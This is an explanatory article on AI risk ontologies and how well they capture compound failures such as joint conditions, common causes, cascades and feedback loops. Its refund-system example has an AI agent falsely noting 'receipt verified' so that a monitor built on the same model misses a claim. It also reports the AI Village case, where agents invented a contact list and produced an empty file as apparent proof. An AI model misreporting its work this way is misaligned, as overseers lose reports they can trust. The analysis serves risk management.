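# AI Risk Ontologies and Reasoning About Compound Failures

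## Compound failures and what a risk ontology contains

An AI risk ontology is a formal vocabulary for recording what an AI system consists of, what can go wrong with it, who that could hurt and which measures guard against it. Because the vocabulary is formal, software can search the records and draw conclusions from them. Regulation has made such vocabularies more attractive. The European Union's AI Act requires risk management and technical documentation for high-risk systems. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that complying means keeping, querying and sharing large volumes of information about systems whose parts and surroundings keep changing.

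The simplest risk record pairs one hazard with one harm, but many failures do not fit that form. A compound failure is one that no single cause explains. It may require several conditions to coincide, or it may arise because one fault disables several safeguards at once, an error passes from part to part, or a system's output feeds back and distorts its own settings. An ontology may contain every ingredient of such a failure without indicating that they belong together. Anyone who maintains such records faces the practical question of how far formal links can show these connections and what other methods have to add.

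### Facts, rules and inferences

A taxonomy only sorts things into categories. The MIT risk taxonomy, as Golpayegani and colleagues describe it, collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and sorts them twice, by source and by consequence. This helps an analyst find a risk and others in the same category, but it does not show which risks make each other worse or which safeguard deals with which risk. An ontology adds relations between the categories, such as "runs on", "can cause" or "guards against", and rules about those relations.

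The facts about particular systems go into a knowledge graph. The term has no settled definition; Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, use it for a graph of data whose nodes stand for things and whose labelled links stand for relations between them. A reasoner is a program that takes the ontology and the graph and derives statements that follow logically from the two. Three facts are enough to show one at work:

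- The refund agent *runs on* the base model.
- The base model *has the hazard* "blind spot for altered receipts".
- The blind spot for altered receipts *can cause* a loss of money.

Suppose the ontology also has a rule that if a system runs on something that has a hazard, and the hazard can cause a harm, then the system can contribute to the harm. The reasoner now adds a fourth statement, which nobody entered, that the refund agent can contribute to a loss of money. Hogan and colleagues give a simpler example: from "Santiago is the capital of Chile" and "all capitals are cities" it follows that Santiago is a city. The facts and the rule *entail* the new statement, meaning that it is true in every situation in which they are true. If the refund agent in fact never looks at receipts, the rule is too broad, and the reasoner will still derive the false conclusion. A reasoner may also miss statements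 that do follow. Hogan and colleagues explain that when an ontology can use the full range of features, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a statement follows. Practical reasoners therefore accept only restricted ontologies, or miss some conclusions, or may never finish on certain inputs.

The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for writing ontologies, uses an open-world assumption, under which a link missing from the graph is unknown rather than false. Databases usually use a closed-world assumption, under which anything they do not contain counts as false. If a graph links no hazard to a system, an open-world reasoner will not infer that the system has no hazards, and people using the graph should not assume so either.

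### Hazard, harm and control

Harm is damage to people, groups, organisations or the environment. A hazard is a source of potential harm. In AI, it is often a capability, property or tendency of a model, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Golpayegani and colleagues take their definition of a hazard from the risk vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where a hazard is one type of "risk source", an element that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". The ISO definition therefore allows for compound failures, but it doesn't specify how to record the combination.

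Analysts disagree about when a condition counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety arguments for advanced AI, gives the example of a misspecified goal. Safety researchers commonly treat it as a hazard in its own right, but it may be one only in a system that is also superintelligent and scheming. Depending on the answer, a graph would contain either one hazard or a combination of three conditions.

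A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or reduce a hazard or its harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) separates prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which limit the consequences once a failure has begun. A control is also part of the system, which matters for compound failures because the control has hazards of its own and may share them with what it guards.

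Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from a different tradition in safety engineering and uses "hazard" differently. It looks for unsafe commands and feedback in a model of who controls what. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a state or set of conditions of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. They list "brake failure" among the common mistakes because it is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. By their definition, the blind spot for altered receipts would not be a hazard either, but the condition "the system pays refunds that customers are not owed" would be. The plainest way to distinguish the two notions is to reserve *hazard* for the source of potential harm and call the STPA notion a *hazardous state*.

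The difference causes errors when someone merges records from both traditions. The STPA handbook advises analysts to keep to about seven to ten system-level hazards, while a catalogue of hazards in the ISO sense can run to hundreds, so a count over the merged list is meaningless. Other errors are harder to notice. If the ontology declares that only components have hazards, and someone imports "the refund system has the hazard of paying refunds that customers are not owed", the reasoner will infer that the whole refund system is a component. A sound merger needs separate classes for hazards and hazardous states. A hazard can bring about a hazardous state, which can lead to harm, and someone who understands the system has to link each hazard to the states it can bring about.

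### A small refund system

The following fictional system is small enough that a reader can check by hand what any method finds or misses. A company lets customers claim refunds by uploading a receipt. A refund agent, which is an AI model with authority to pay, decides each claim, and a monitor model gives every decision a suspicion score. The company built both on the same base model. Decisions that score below an alarm threshold take effect at once, and those that score above it go to a human reviewer, who approves or overturns them. Once a week the company adjusts the threshold based on the reviewer's past decisions. If the reviewer has approved nearly everything, the company raises the threshold, assuming the alarms were false. If the reviewer has overturned many decisions, the company lowers it.

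The harm of interest is the money the company loses when it pays a false claim. Once the agent accepts the claim, this can happen in two ways. Either the monitor raises no alarm, or it raises one and the reviewer approves the payment anyway.

These elements are all ordinary. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026 about their use of AI agents, mention customer-service agents with authority over refunds. They also list a shared base model and overloaded reviewers among the conditions that make failures more likely.

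### Four kinds of compound failure

*Joint conditions* are conditions that produce a failure together when none of them would do so alone. In the refund system, a forged receipt deceives the agent on a day when the reviewer has a long queue. The monitor raises an alarm, but the reviewer only glances at the case and approves it. The reviewer would have caught the forgery on a quiet day, and rushing would have done no harm if every customer had been honest. Joint conditions need not include a broken part. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked as intended on car ferries, where cars move with their engines off, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks had removed the disabled cars.

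*Common cause* means that one underlying fault disables several parts or controls at once. The International Electrotechnical Commission, in Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), defines these as failures of several items that would otherwise be considered independent, and notes that they make redundancy less effective. The refund system has this weakness because its agent and monitor share a base model. If that model cannot recognise a certain kind of altered receipt, the agent accepts the claim, the monitor does not flag it, and the claim never reaches the reviewer. A second AI model from another supplier would help, though perhaps less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Those models were answering leaderboard questions,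 not checking each other's decisions, so the figure supports the concern but does not show how often a monitor would miss another model's errors.

A common cause can also create a hazard and disable the control meant to contain it. In one of the 2013 aircraft battery malfunctions that Leveson and Thomas describe, the battery gave off smoke, and the malfunction also cut power to the unit that operated the smoke-removal valves.

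In a *cascade*, a failure in one part causes failures in others. Cascades are easy to confuse with common-cause failures, which, according to a drilling-industry definition in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, "are not consequences of each other". Suppose the refund agent writes "receipt verified" into a case file although it verified nothing. The monitor reads the file, accepts the note as fact and lowers its score. If the claim reaches the reviewer for some other reason, the reviewer sees the note and the low score, and approves the claim. Reid and colleagues report that in a chain of planner, executor and critic models that Barrak studied, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later models corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

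Common causes and cascades call for different remedies. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was asked to look it up, it created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The models came from different companies, as Reid and colleagues point out in their account, but the error still spread. Using different models weakens a common cause, but the refund company would protect itself better against a cascade by having the monitor read the receipt itself and ignore the agent's note.

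A *feedback loop* arises when a system's output influences its later behaviour. In the refund system, the loop runs through the threshold. A tired reviewer approves almost everything, so the company takes the approvals as a sign of false alarms and raises the threshold, and more false claims then pass without an alarm. Those claims never reach the reviewer, so they produce no decisions that could lead the company to lower the threshold again. But a higher threshold also shortens the queue, and a rested reviewer may start to overturn decisions again. Whether the loop drifts or settles depends on which effect is stronger and how fast each one acts, which a list of the system's parts does not show. Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts who study each component separately and then combine the results assume, among other things, that there are no feedback loops, which is false for the refund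 system.

Real failures can mix these kinds. For example, the shared blind spot is a common cause, and a missed alarm that results from it can be one of the joint conditions for a loss.

### Five questions for any method

People who build ontologies usually begin by writing *competency questions*, questions that the finished ontology must be able to answer. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote four sets for their ontology. They concern which systems count as high-risk, what a system is for, how to document it and its risks, and how to register it with the EU. Those are sensible questions for legal compliance, but how hazards combine is not among their topics. Compound failures call for a different list:

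1. Which hazards apply here?
2. Which of them combine?
3. What else fails if this control fails?
4. How likely is the combination?
5. What has nobody written down?

A good search can answer the first question. If someone has linked the blind spot to the base model and the base model to the refund agent, a query can follow those links and return the blind spot. This is useful, but it is retrieval or something close to it. To reason about compound failures in a stronger sense, a method must be able to answer at least some of the other four questions.

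The second question shows the difference between retrieving a link and deriving one. If an engineer notices that the agent and the monitor share a blind spot and enters that as a fact, a query will return it, but the engineer made the connection. Now suppose nobody has noticed, and the graph holds only separate facts: the agent runs on the base model, the monitor runs on the base model, the monitor checks the agent, and the base model has a blind spot. Given a rule that a check is unreliable wherever it shares a hazard with the thing it checks, software can derive the combination. It will also apply the rule to every other pair in the graph, including pairs created later when a supplier changes a model. Someone still has to write the rule, but it covers cases its author never considered.

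To find out what else fails when a control fails, an analyst has to trace the consequences. If the reviewer becomes careless, the company loses a check on today's claims, and the data it uses to set next week's threshold becomes unreliable. A graph that records only "the reviewer guards against false claims" includes the first consequence but omits the second.

Likelihood needs numbers, and logic alone supplies none: "can cause" covers both the daily event and the one that happens once in a century. Multiplying the separate failure rates is not enough either. The probability that the agent and the monitor both miss a false claim is

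P(agent misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the agent missed).

An analyst may replace the second factor with the monitor's ordinary miss rate only if the two failures are independent. A shared blind spot makes the second factor larger, possibly close to one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. It also argues that estimates need an explicit causal scenario behind them, which connects the fourth question to the second and third.

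The fifth question is the hardest for any graph-based system, because a reasoner derives only what follows from the facts and rules people gave it. If nobody recorded that the company retunes the threshold from the reviewer's decisions, no query or rule will find the feedback loop. At most, the open-world assumption keeps the missing fact from being treated as evidence that there is no loop. Finding that fact takes a procedure that makes people re-examine the system, for instance by asking who changes each setting and what information they use.

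## Choosing an ontology and recording hazards, harms and controls

To record the refund system, an analyst needs a schema, which is a set of classes and relations for organizing the facts. A company could write its own, but a published schema saves work and makes it easier to exchange records with suppliers, auditors and regulators. Most risk schemas link things of different kinds, such as a hazard to a harm or a control to a risk. Recording how failures combine also requires links between two risks, two hazards or two controls. Published AI schemas have few such links, and most of those links represent relations other than cause and effect.

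### AIRO

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is a natural first candidate. Golpayegani and colleagues designed it around the EU AI Act and used ISO standards for terms the Act doesn't define. It has 56 classes, such as "AI System" and "Risk Control", 61 object properties (relations between two things), and three properties that attach plain values such as dates. One half of AIRO describes a system and its use, including its purpose, its models, its provider and the people it affects. The other half describes risk, and the relation *has risk* connects the two.

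The risk half forms a chain. The specification, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, gives its main links:

- A risk source, such as a hazard or a threat, *is risk source for* a risk.
- A risk *has consequence* a consequence, which is the direct outcome for someone's objectives.
- A consequence *has impact* an impact, which is the outcome for individuals, groups, society or the environment.
- A risk control *modifies* any of these four. Narrower relations specify whether it detects, mitigates or eliminates them.

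The split between consequence and impact addresses the criticism that the ISO standards cover risk from an organisation's perspective, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The money the refund company loses on a false claim is a consequence. If the company reacts by making honest customers wait longer for refunds, the delay is an impact.

A relation can have a *domain*, the class of thing it starts from, and a *range*, the class of thing it points to. For *is risk source for*, the domain is risk source and the range is risk. A reasoner adds the declared class to whatever someone enters rather than rejecting entries of the wrong class, as in the earlier example of the refund system that became a component.

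According to their domains and ranges, two of AIRO's relations link controls to each other. *Is followed by control* gives their order, and *is part of control* records that one belongs to another. Neither means that one control depends on another or fails with it. No relation links risks to each other or hazards to each other. *Has impact* can link one impact to another because AIRO counts every impact as a consequence, though this is apparently a side effect.

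An analyst can work around part of this. The specification lists no rule against entering the same item as both a risk and a risk source. For example, a long queue can lead to a careless review, which is itself a source of another risk, paying a false claim. Entering items in both roles lets the analyst build a chain of any length, which is enough to represent a simple cascade.

Joint conditions are harder to record. If a forged receipt and a long queue both point to the same risk, the graph does not show whether either is enough on its own or both are needed. AIRO's published definition of a risk source also omits the ISO wording "alone or in combination".

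### VAIR and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

AIRO's classes are general, and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific ones in hierarchies beneath them. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, these include 118 purposes for using AI, 44 risk sources, 20 controls, 5 impacts and only 4 consequences. VAIR divides purposes so finely because whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends largely on its use.

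The lists a risk analyst would use are less complete. In Golpaygani, Pandit and Lewis's *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, 25 of the 44 risk sources concern data, such as biased or incomplete training data. "Model risk source" has no subdivisions, so the blind spot for altered receipts would go under that broad heading. None of the five impacts is a financial loss. VAIR also classes overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI system's output automatically, as an impact, which puts it at the end of the causal chain. In the refund system it belongs near the start, because a reviewer who trusts the agent's note too much lets false claims through.

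Both ontologies have since become part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. DPV began as a vocabulary for describing the use of personal data under European privacy law. After Golpayegani and colleagues proposed their concepts, the group widened DPV's scope to include AI. It created extensions for AI and for the AI Act, and expanded the existing ones for technology and risk.

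DPV handles roles more flexibly than AIRO. *Risk Extension* (Esteves, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human error, which is a risk source when a developer introduces a bug, a risk when a user of badly designed software accidentally deletes data, and a consequence when someone recovering from a data breach restores the wrong backup. DPV therefore marks each concept with the roles it *can* play, and the analyst chooses one for each case. It lists overreliance on technology as a potential risk source. It also separates *insufficient* human oversight, where the person cannot identify the problem, as in the refund reviewer's case, from *ineffective* oversight, where the person sees the problem but can do nothing about it.

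DPV does have a link from risk to risk. W3C's *risk owl*, the OWL version of the extension, includes *has residual risk*, which links a risk to what remains of it after treatment. It would join "false claims without a monitor" to "false claims with a monitor", which are the same risk at two stages. Esteves and colleagues list twenty relations for controls, from "detects" to "transfers", all describing what a control does to a risk or a related concept. DPV also suggests numbers for likelihood, such as 0.75 for "high", and has matrices that turn likelihood and severity into a risk level. Users can change the numbers, and each matrix rates one risk at a time.

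### How well the ontologies have been tested

Golpayegani and colleagues tested AIRO and VAIR against their competency questions. In the AIRO specification, for instance, the questions for deciding whether a system is high-risk cover its domain, purpose, capability, deployer and the people subject to it. They also modelled three cases by hand: a hypothetical tool that monitors students during online exams, Uber's facial recognition check on its drivers, and VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be assaulted again.

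VioGén is the most instructive case because it involves a compound failure. The score depends on a questionnaire whose wording and timing could distort the answers. As a safeguard, police officers may raise a score that seems too low. An audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite found that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs, so the system's output weakened the control meant to correct it. AIRO has classes for the score, the officers and the override, but no relation for recording that a risk weakens a control.

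Golpayegani and colleagues also ran two reasoners to look for contradictions, and a scanner called OOPS! to look for common design mistakes. OOPS! flagged missing domains and ranges, and classes that hadn't been declared disjoint. The researchers had left these out on purpose to keep AIRO flexible. A second scanner, FOOPS!, gave both ontologies full marks for being easy to find and reuse. These tools check how well an ontology is built and published, but they would not flag the lack of a relation that a risk analyst needs.

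Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed about 111 separate works that cite their earlier papers. Of these, 63 cite the AIRO paper and 58 cite the VAIR paper, with ten citing both. In the AIRO group, 22 works reused the ontology, one of them for probabilistic risk analysis, and 8 works in the VAIR group reused VAIR. Only two works evaluated AIRO or VAIR. Reuse on this scale, including by research groups at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs, suggests that people find the vocabulary convenient.

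No one has tested whether different analysts would record the same system in the same way, or whether building the graph helps anyone notice a hazard they had missed. Both questions matter for compound failures. If one analyst enters overreliance as an impact and another enters it as a risk source, a query that works on one graph will fail on the other. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited set of illustrative examples, and they selected and modelled all three themselves. A more informative trial would give several teams the same system description and compare their graphs.

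### AI Atlas Nexus and the MIT repositories

IBM's AI Atlas Nexus, formerly Risk Atlas Nexus, combines lists of AI risks from many organisations, which often use different names for the same risk. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the ontology and knowledge graph used to map these lists onto each other. For example, IBM's "hallucination" corresponds to "confabulation" in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the sample output of IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, the graph contains 556 risks.

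These mappings link risks by comparing their meanings. The specification page, IBM's *Class: Risk*, lists five types: exact, close, related, broader and narrower match. None of them means that one risk causes or worsens another, although a diagram of the mappings can look like a network of interacting risks. Two risks joined by a close match are nearly the same risk, so an analyst who treats them as two joint conditions would count one condition twice.

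According to IBM's *Slot: hasRelatedRisk*, the relation *has related risk* links systems, agents, tests and other items to a risk, but it cannot link one risk to another. The schema does allow AIRO's *detects risk concept* to start from a risk, but this looks like a mistake, since IBM's *Slot: detectsRiskConcept* describes it as a relation for controls. For linking one control to another, the general class in IBM's *Class: Control* has only the same five kinds of match.

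For each risk, AI Atlas Nexus can record two kinds of countermeasure: detectors and recommended actions. Detectors run alongside a model and flag problems such as social bias or an attempt to manipulate its instructions. Recommended actions are steps for an organisation to take, many of them from NIST's framework. Coverage is uneven. For example, the sample record in IBM's quickstart guide is "evasion attack", in which someone alters an input slightly so that a model gets it wrong. This record is mapped to several other lists but has no detector or recommended action.

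The definitions that Bagehorn and colleagues collect describe interactions in prose. "Improper retraining" describes a feedback loop, in which a model's bad outputs enter its training data and it then produces more of them. "Extraction attack" describes a cascade, in which a successful attacker gains information that helps with further attacks. "Incorrect risk testing" describes how a badly chosen metric leads people to misunderstand a risk and perhaps not to apply the control for it. A query that follows links won't return these interactions, because each is recorded only as text attached to a single risk.

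AI Atlas Nexus can also propose which risks to record. As Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, a user describes an application and chooses one of nine risk lists, and a language model selects the risks that seem relevant. The user then reviews the selection and can look up related controls and benchmarks. This should make it faster to answer the first of the five questions, which hazards apply. It helps less with the second, which hazards combine, because the model returns a list of separate risks. If the user forgets to mention the weekly threshold adjustment, the model also has little information from which to identify a loop. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but not how often the model misses a relevant risk.

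The MIT AI Risk Repository, a set of spreadsheets listing 1,725 risks, is simpler still. Its Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by source but does not link causes to effects. A companion catalogue from 2025 sorts 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks into four categories. Both work best as checklists. An analyst can check whether each entry applies to the refund system and record the ones that do in a schema with more relations.

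### A schema that links risks to each other

*A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents an ontology with the kind of link that AIRO lacks. Its *depends on* relation links one risk to another, to represent cascades. Its *triggers* relation links one event to another, and *causes* links an event to a risk. An analyst could use the last two to record that an export ban triggers a shortage and that the shortage causes a production risk.

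What the system does with these links is more modest. It scores 250 historical events partly by their connections, using the factor

1 + 0.4 ln(1 + *r*) + 0.2 ln(1 + *o*) + 0.3 ln(1 + *t*),

where *r* is the total severity of the risks an event causes, *o* the total benefit of the opportunities it creates, and *t* the number of events it triggers. Only direct triggers count. An event that triggers three others gains 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. An event that triggers just one other gains about 0.21, even if that one goes on to trigger ten more. A long cascade can therefore score lower than a short one with more branches.

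The scoring does not use *depends on*. Cascades between risks affect the ranking only through weights that the researchers set by hand for whole categories. They gave higher weights to categories whose disruptions tend to spread, such as geopolitical risk.

Few of the individual risks have such links either. Salkić and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, in an early-2025 setup that is now dated, to extract risks and opportunities from the public documents of five companies. Merging duplicates left 76,207 items. The model gave each item a name, a category and a one-sentence justification, but no dependencies on other items. A second model judged 76.0% of a sample of 500 to be fully valid and another 16.6% partly valid. Nobody measured how many risks the process had missed. The six competency questions include tracing a past event to the risks it affects, but not finding risks that are dangerous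 together. A *depends on* relation is useful for compound failures only once someone has filled it in and a calculation or rule uses it.

The published schemas compare as follows:

| Schema | Links between risks or hazards | Links between controls |
|---|---|---|
| AIRO | None direct; chains are possible if an item is both risk and risk source | Order; part of a larger control |
| VAIR | Broader and narrower categories | Broader and narrower categories |
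| DPV risk extension | Residual risk; chains through changing roles | Its twenty control relations point to risk concepts |
| AI Atlas Nexus | Five kinds of match in meaning | The same five kinds of match |
| MIT repositories | Shared category | Shared category |
| Semiconductor ontology | *Depends on* between risks; *triggers* between events | No class for controls |

### Recording the refund system

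Most facts about the refund system fit easily into AIRO. The system as a whole is an AI system, the agent and the monitor are components, and *has model* links each of them to the same base model. A forged receipt is a threat, paying a false claim is a risk, and the lost money is a consequence. The monitor *detects* the risk, the human review *mitigates* it, and the monitor *is followed by* the review.

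The blind spot for altered receipts is a hazard, but AIRO has no relation that links a component to its hazards. It does offer *has vulnerability*, which links something to a property that makes it susceptible to a risk source. The analyst can enter the blind spot as both a hazard and a vulnerability, link the base model to it with *has vulnerability*, and record that the forged receipt *exploits* it.

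The other difficult entry is the monitor, which is both a component and a control. A single entry with both classes works well. If the analyst creates separate entries for the monitor as software and as a safeguard, the safeguard has no connection to the base model. A rule that looks for weaknesses shared by a control and what it checks would then find nothing, even though the graph contains every fact the rule needs.

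The facts about interaction fit less well:

| Fact | Closest AIRO entry | What has no place |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the monitor share a base model | Both link to the same model | That one fault can disable both |
| A forgery passes review only when the queue is long | Two risk sources for one risk | That both must be present |
| The agent's note misleads the monitor | The note is the agent's output and the monitor's input | That an error can pass along with it |
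| A long queue makes the reviewer careless | The review *has risk* "careless review", and the queue is its source | That the review then stops protecting the company |
| The company sets the threshold from the reviewer's decisions | A planned weekly change to the threshold | Which data drive the change, and in which direction |

Two of the five gaps are easier to fill than the others. For the shared model, the graph already holds the necessary facts, and the conclusion follows from them by a general rule. The same is true of the agent's note if the company assumes that any output one component passes to another can carry an error. In the other three cases, the graph lacks part of the fact, and no rule can recover it.

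The feedback loop is the most awkward case. If an analyst enters the reviewer as the source of the decisions, a reasoner will infer that the reviewer is an AI system or component, because AIRO defines the subject of *produces output* that way.

OWL allows anyone to add relations, and the refund company would need only a few. *Weakens* could link a hazard or risk to a control, and *is set from* could link the threshold to the reviewer's decisions. An ordinary link connects only two things, so the usual way to record joint conditions is to give the combination its own entry, here "forged receipt during a long queue". That entry links to each condition it requires and to the false payment it leads to.

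Software at a supplier or regulator will not recognise the company's private additions. The company should therefore keep AIRO's standard links and add its own relations alongside them, so that others can still read the basic record, though not the interactions.

### Keeping the records up to date

A risk graph can go out of date when the law, the vocabulary or the system changes. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven successive texts of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024. AIRO's general classes hardly changed, apart from some definitions, but the specific ones kept multiplying, so VAIR became a separate vocabulary. When lawmakers dropped some uses from the high-risk list, VAIR kept the corresponding purposes for completeness, so a purpose in VAIR may not be on the Act's list. Further amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, and the Act has a procedure for changing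 the high-risk list again.

New versions of a vocabulary can break a graph even when the law stays the same. W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.2* lists corrections to typos in the identifiers of some concepts, so records that use the old identifiers no longer match. W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026) shows that the next release changed the meaning of a purpose. W3C describes the fixes as simple, and for a small graph they are. But a change of meaning is harder to notice than a change of identifier, because a query still returns an answer, which may be wrong, instead of typically returning nothing, which looks odd.

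A change to AIRO affects which things a rule covers. An archived version, *AIRO*, groups risks, risk sources, consequences and planned changes as "events". The current specification puts the first three under "risk concept" and leaves out planned changes. The weekly threshold adjustment is a planned change, so a rule about all events would have covered it under the old version, but a rule about all risk concepts does not cover it now. To catch such problems, the company can record which version it uses and, after each update, rerun a fixed set of queries with known answers.

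Changes to the system itself are more frequent and more dangerous. If the company moves its monitor to a different base model and nobody updates the graph, the graph will still show a common cause that no longer exists, and people will waste some attention on it. It is worse if two components that used different models come to share one, because an outdated graph will make them look independent. AIRO has fields for versions, planned changes and their frequency, but someone has to fill them in.

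The company can automate part of this. Its deployment settings already specify which model each component uses, and a script can copy that into the graph every night. But no file records how the company uses the reviewer's decisions to set the threshold. If the manager in charge starts using customer complaints instead, the graph will be wrong until somebody asks the manager and corrects it.

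## What a logical reasoner can infer about combined hazards

How much a reasoner can infer about compound failures in the refund company's graph depends on which rules people have written and which rules the language can express. A study at Siemens shows how much a reasoner can infer with a realistic set of rules, and the refund system is small enough to show what the language can't express.

### From questionnaire answers to hazards

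Siemens assesses its AI projects with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a system processes personal data. Experts then apply 63 rules by hand to identify hazards from combinations of answers. Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder (2026), in *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*, describe this process as slow, hard to audit and inconsistent between assessors. They used a language model to translate rules into OWL and the HermiT reasoner to apply them. Their ontology combines AIRO with an internal Siemens extension that adds a catalogue of hazards.

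Their running example is an invented HR chatbot that acts fully autonomously, runs on a fine-tuned language model, handles employees' personal data and answers in text. One rule flags hallucination for any system that has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. In logical notation, the rule is

AISystem ⊓ ∃hasModel.AIModel ⊓ ∃producesOutput.(Text ⊔ Audio ⊔ Image ⊔ Video) ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{Hallucination}

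Here ⊓ means "and", ⊔ means "or", and ∃ means "at least one". The sign ⊑ means that whatever fits the description on the left also fits the one on the right. A general statement of this kind is an *axiom*. The inference then runs as follows:

1. The questionnaire answers go into the graph as facts: the chatbot is an AI system, it has a certain model, and it produces an output of the class "text".
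2. HermiT compares these facts with the left side of the axiom and finds that the chatbot fits every part.
3. It adds the right side as a new fact, that the chatbot has the relevant hazard "hallucination".
4. The hazard belongs to the category "reliability and robustness" in the ontology, so a report can list it there without another rule.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary rule engine could evaluate the same conditions. They chose OWL because it does this grouping automatically, lets a company add new kinds of output or hazard without rewriting existing rules, and produces a result that other graph tools can read.

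Goyal and colleagues tested 50 axioms on two systems. The HermiT reasoner inferred 42 hazards for the chatbot and 11 for a real voice assistant, which has less autonomy and handles no personal data. Each run took under a second. The researchers report a comparison with experts for only 15 of the 50 axioms, and the reasoner's results matched the experts' on all 15 for both systems.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers designed the chatbot to trigger as many rules as possible, and all 15 hazards applied to it, so a faulty program that flagged everything would also have got a perfect score. Only the voice assistant, to which seven of the 15 hazards applied, tests whether the rules avoid flagging hazards that don't apply. The agreement also measures only how faithfully the axioms reproduce the company's rules. Nobody tested whether the questionnaire covers the hazards that matter.

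### Errors in axioms that a language model wrote

The language model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. It produced a prototype in hours instead of weeks, but every axiom needed at least one correction. Goyal and colleagues sort the errors into five types:

- The model used one name for both a class and an individual thing, which ontologists call *punning*.
- It gave the wrong address for an ontology it wanted to import, so the import failed without a warning.
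- It wrote an axiom that made the chatbot a kind of hazard instead of something that has a hazard.
- It recorded outputs under the general class "modality" instead of "text" or "audio", so the rules about text and audio never applied.
- It put the ontology, the rules and the project data in a single file. This worked on a local computer but not in graph databases that apply OWL reasoning only to a designated part of the data.

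A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though Goyal and colleagues tested no other.

The paper's explanation of the first error is mistaken. It reports that HermiT rejected the axiom as inconsistent because punning, the use of one name for both a class and an individual, violates OWL 2. The W3C's OWL 2 specification allows punning, and a reasoner treats the two uses as separate things. The first version of OWL did forbid it in the variant that reasoners such as HermiT support. HermiT may well have rejected the file, but punning alone should not have made it inconsistent. The cause could have been another axiom, or how the loading software handled the repeated name. Giving the hazard its own name is still tidier, but a company has no reason to reject a supplier's graph merely because it contains punning.

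The axiom that led HermiT to classify the chatbot as a hazard matters more for anyone relying on a reasoner as a safeguard, because reasoners detect contradictions and this axiom contradicted nothing. The researchers found the error by checking what HermiT inferred about a test system. Declaring that nothing can be both an AI system and a hazard would have made the error a contradiction. AIRO leaves out such declarations, but a company can add a few, as long as it doesn't declare components and controls disjoint, since the refund monitor is both.

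The "modality" error is harder to catch because it keeps a rule from firing rather than producing a wrong statement. To notice this, someone has to know in advance which hazards the test system should have.

### Single hazards and their combinations

The Siemens rules can combine attributes of a system to derive a hazard. For example, one rule flags legal restrictions on automated decisions if a system both processes personal data and is fully autonomous. But none of the rules that Goyal and colleagues describe takes two hazards and derives that they are worse together. For the HR chatbot, the output is a list of 42 separate hazards.

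OWL would allow such rules. An axiom can have "has hazard A and has hazard B" on its left side, and a reasoner will apply it even to hazards it has just inferred. But if people write the rules by hand, they have to review every combination and write a rule for each one that matters. A catalogue of *n* hazards contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so 63 hazards make 1,953 pairs and 39,711 triples. The chatbot's 42 hazards make 861 pairs and 11,480 triples. The voice assistant's 11 hazards make only 55 pairs and 165 triples, which a small team could review in a few days.

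One general rule, "A check is unreliable if it shares a hazard with the thing it checks", can cover every hazard in the catalogue. But the Siemens graph is a poor basis for this rule. Its *has relevant hazard* relation starts from the whole system, so the graph does not show which component has the hazard. The graph also links every system that can hallucinate to the same entry, "hallucination". Under the rule, any two systems that produce text would therefore share a hazard, even if they use unrelated models and fail on different questions. The rule needs more specific entries, such as "this base model's blind spot for altered receipts", each linked to the component that has the hazard.

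### Joint conditions and a shared base model

Joint conditions in the refund system are easy to state. Suppose the company adds a class for claims that it may pay wrongly after review:

Claim ⊓ ∃hasReceipt.ForgedReceipt ⊓ ∃arrivesDuring.LongQueue ⊑ ClaimAtRisk

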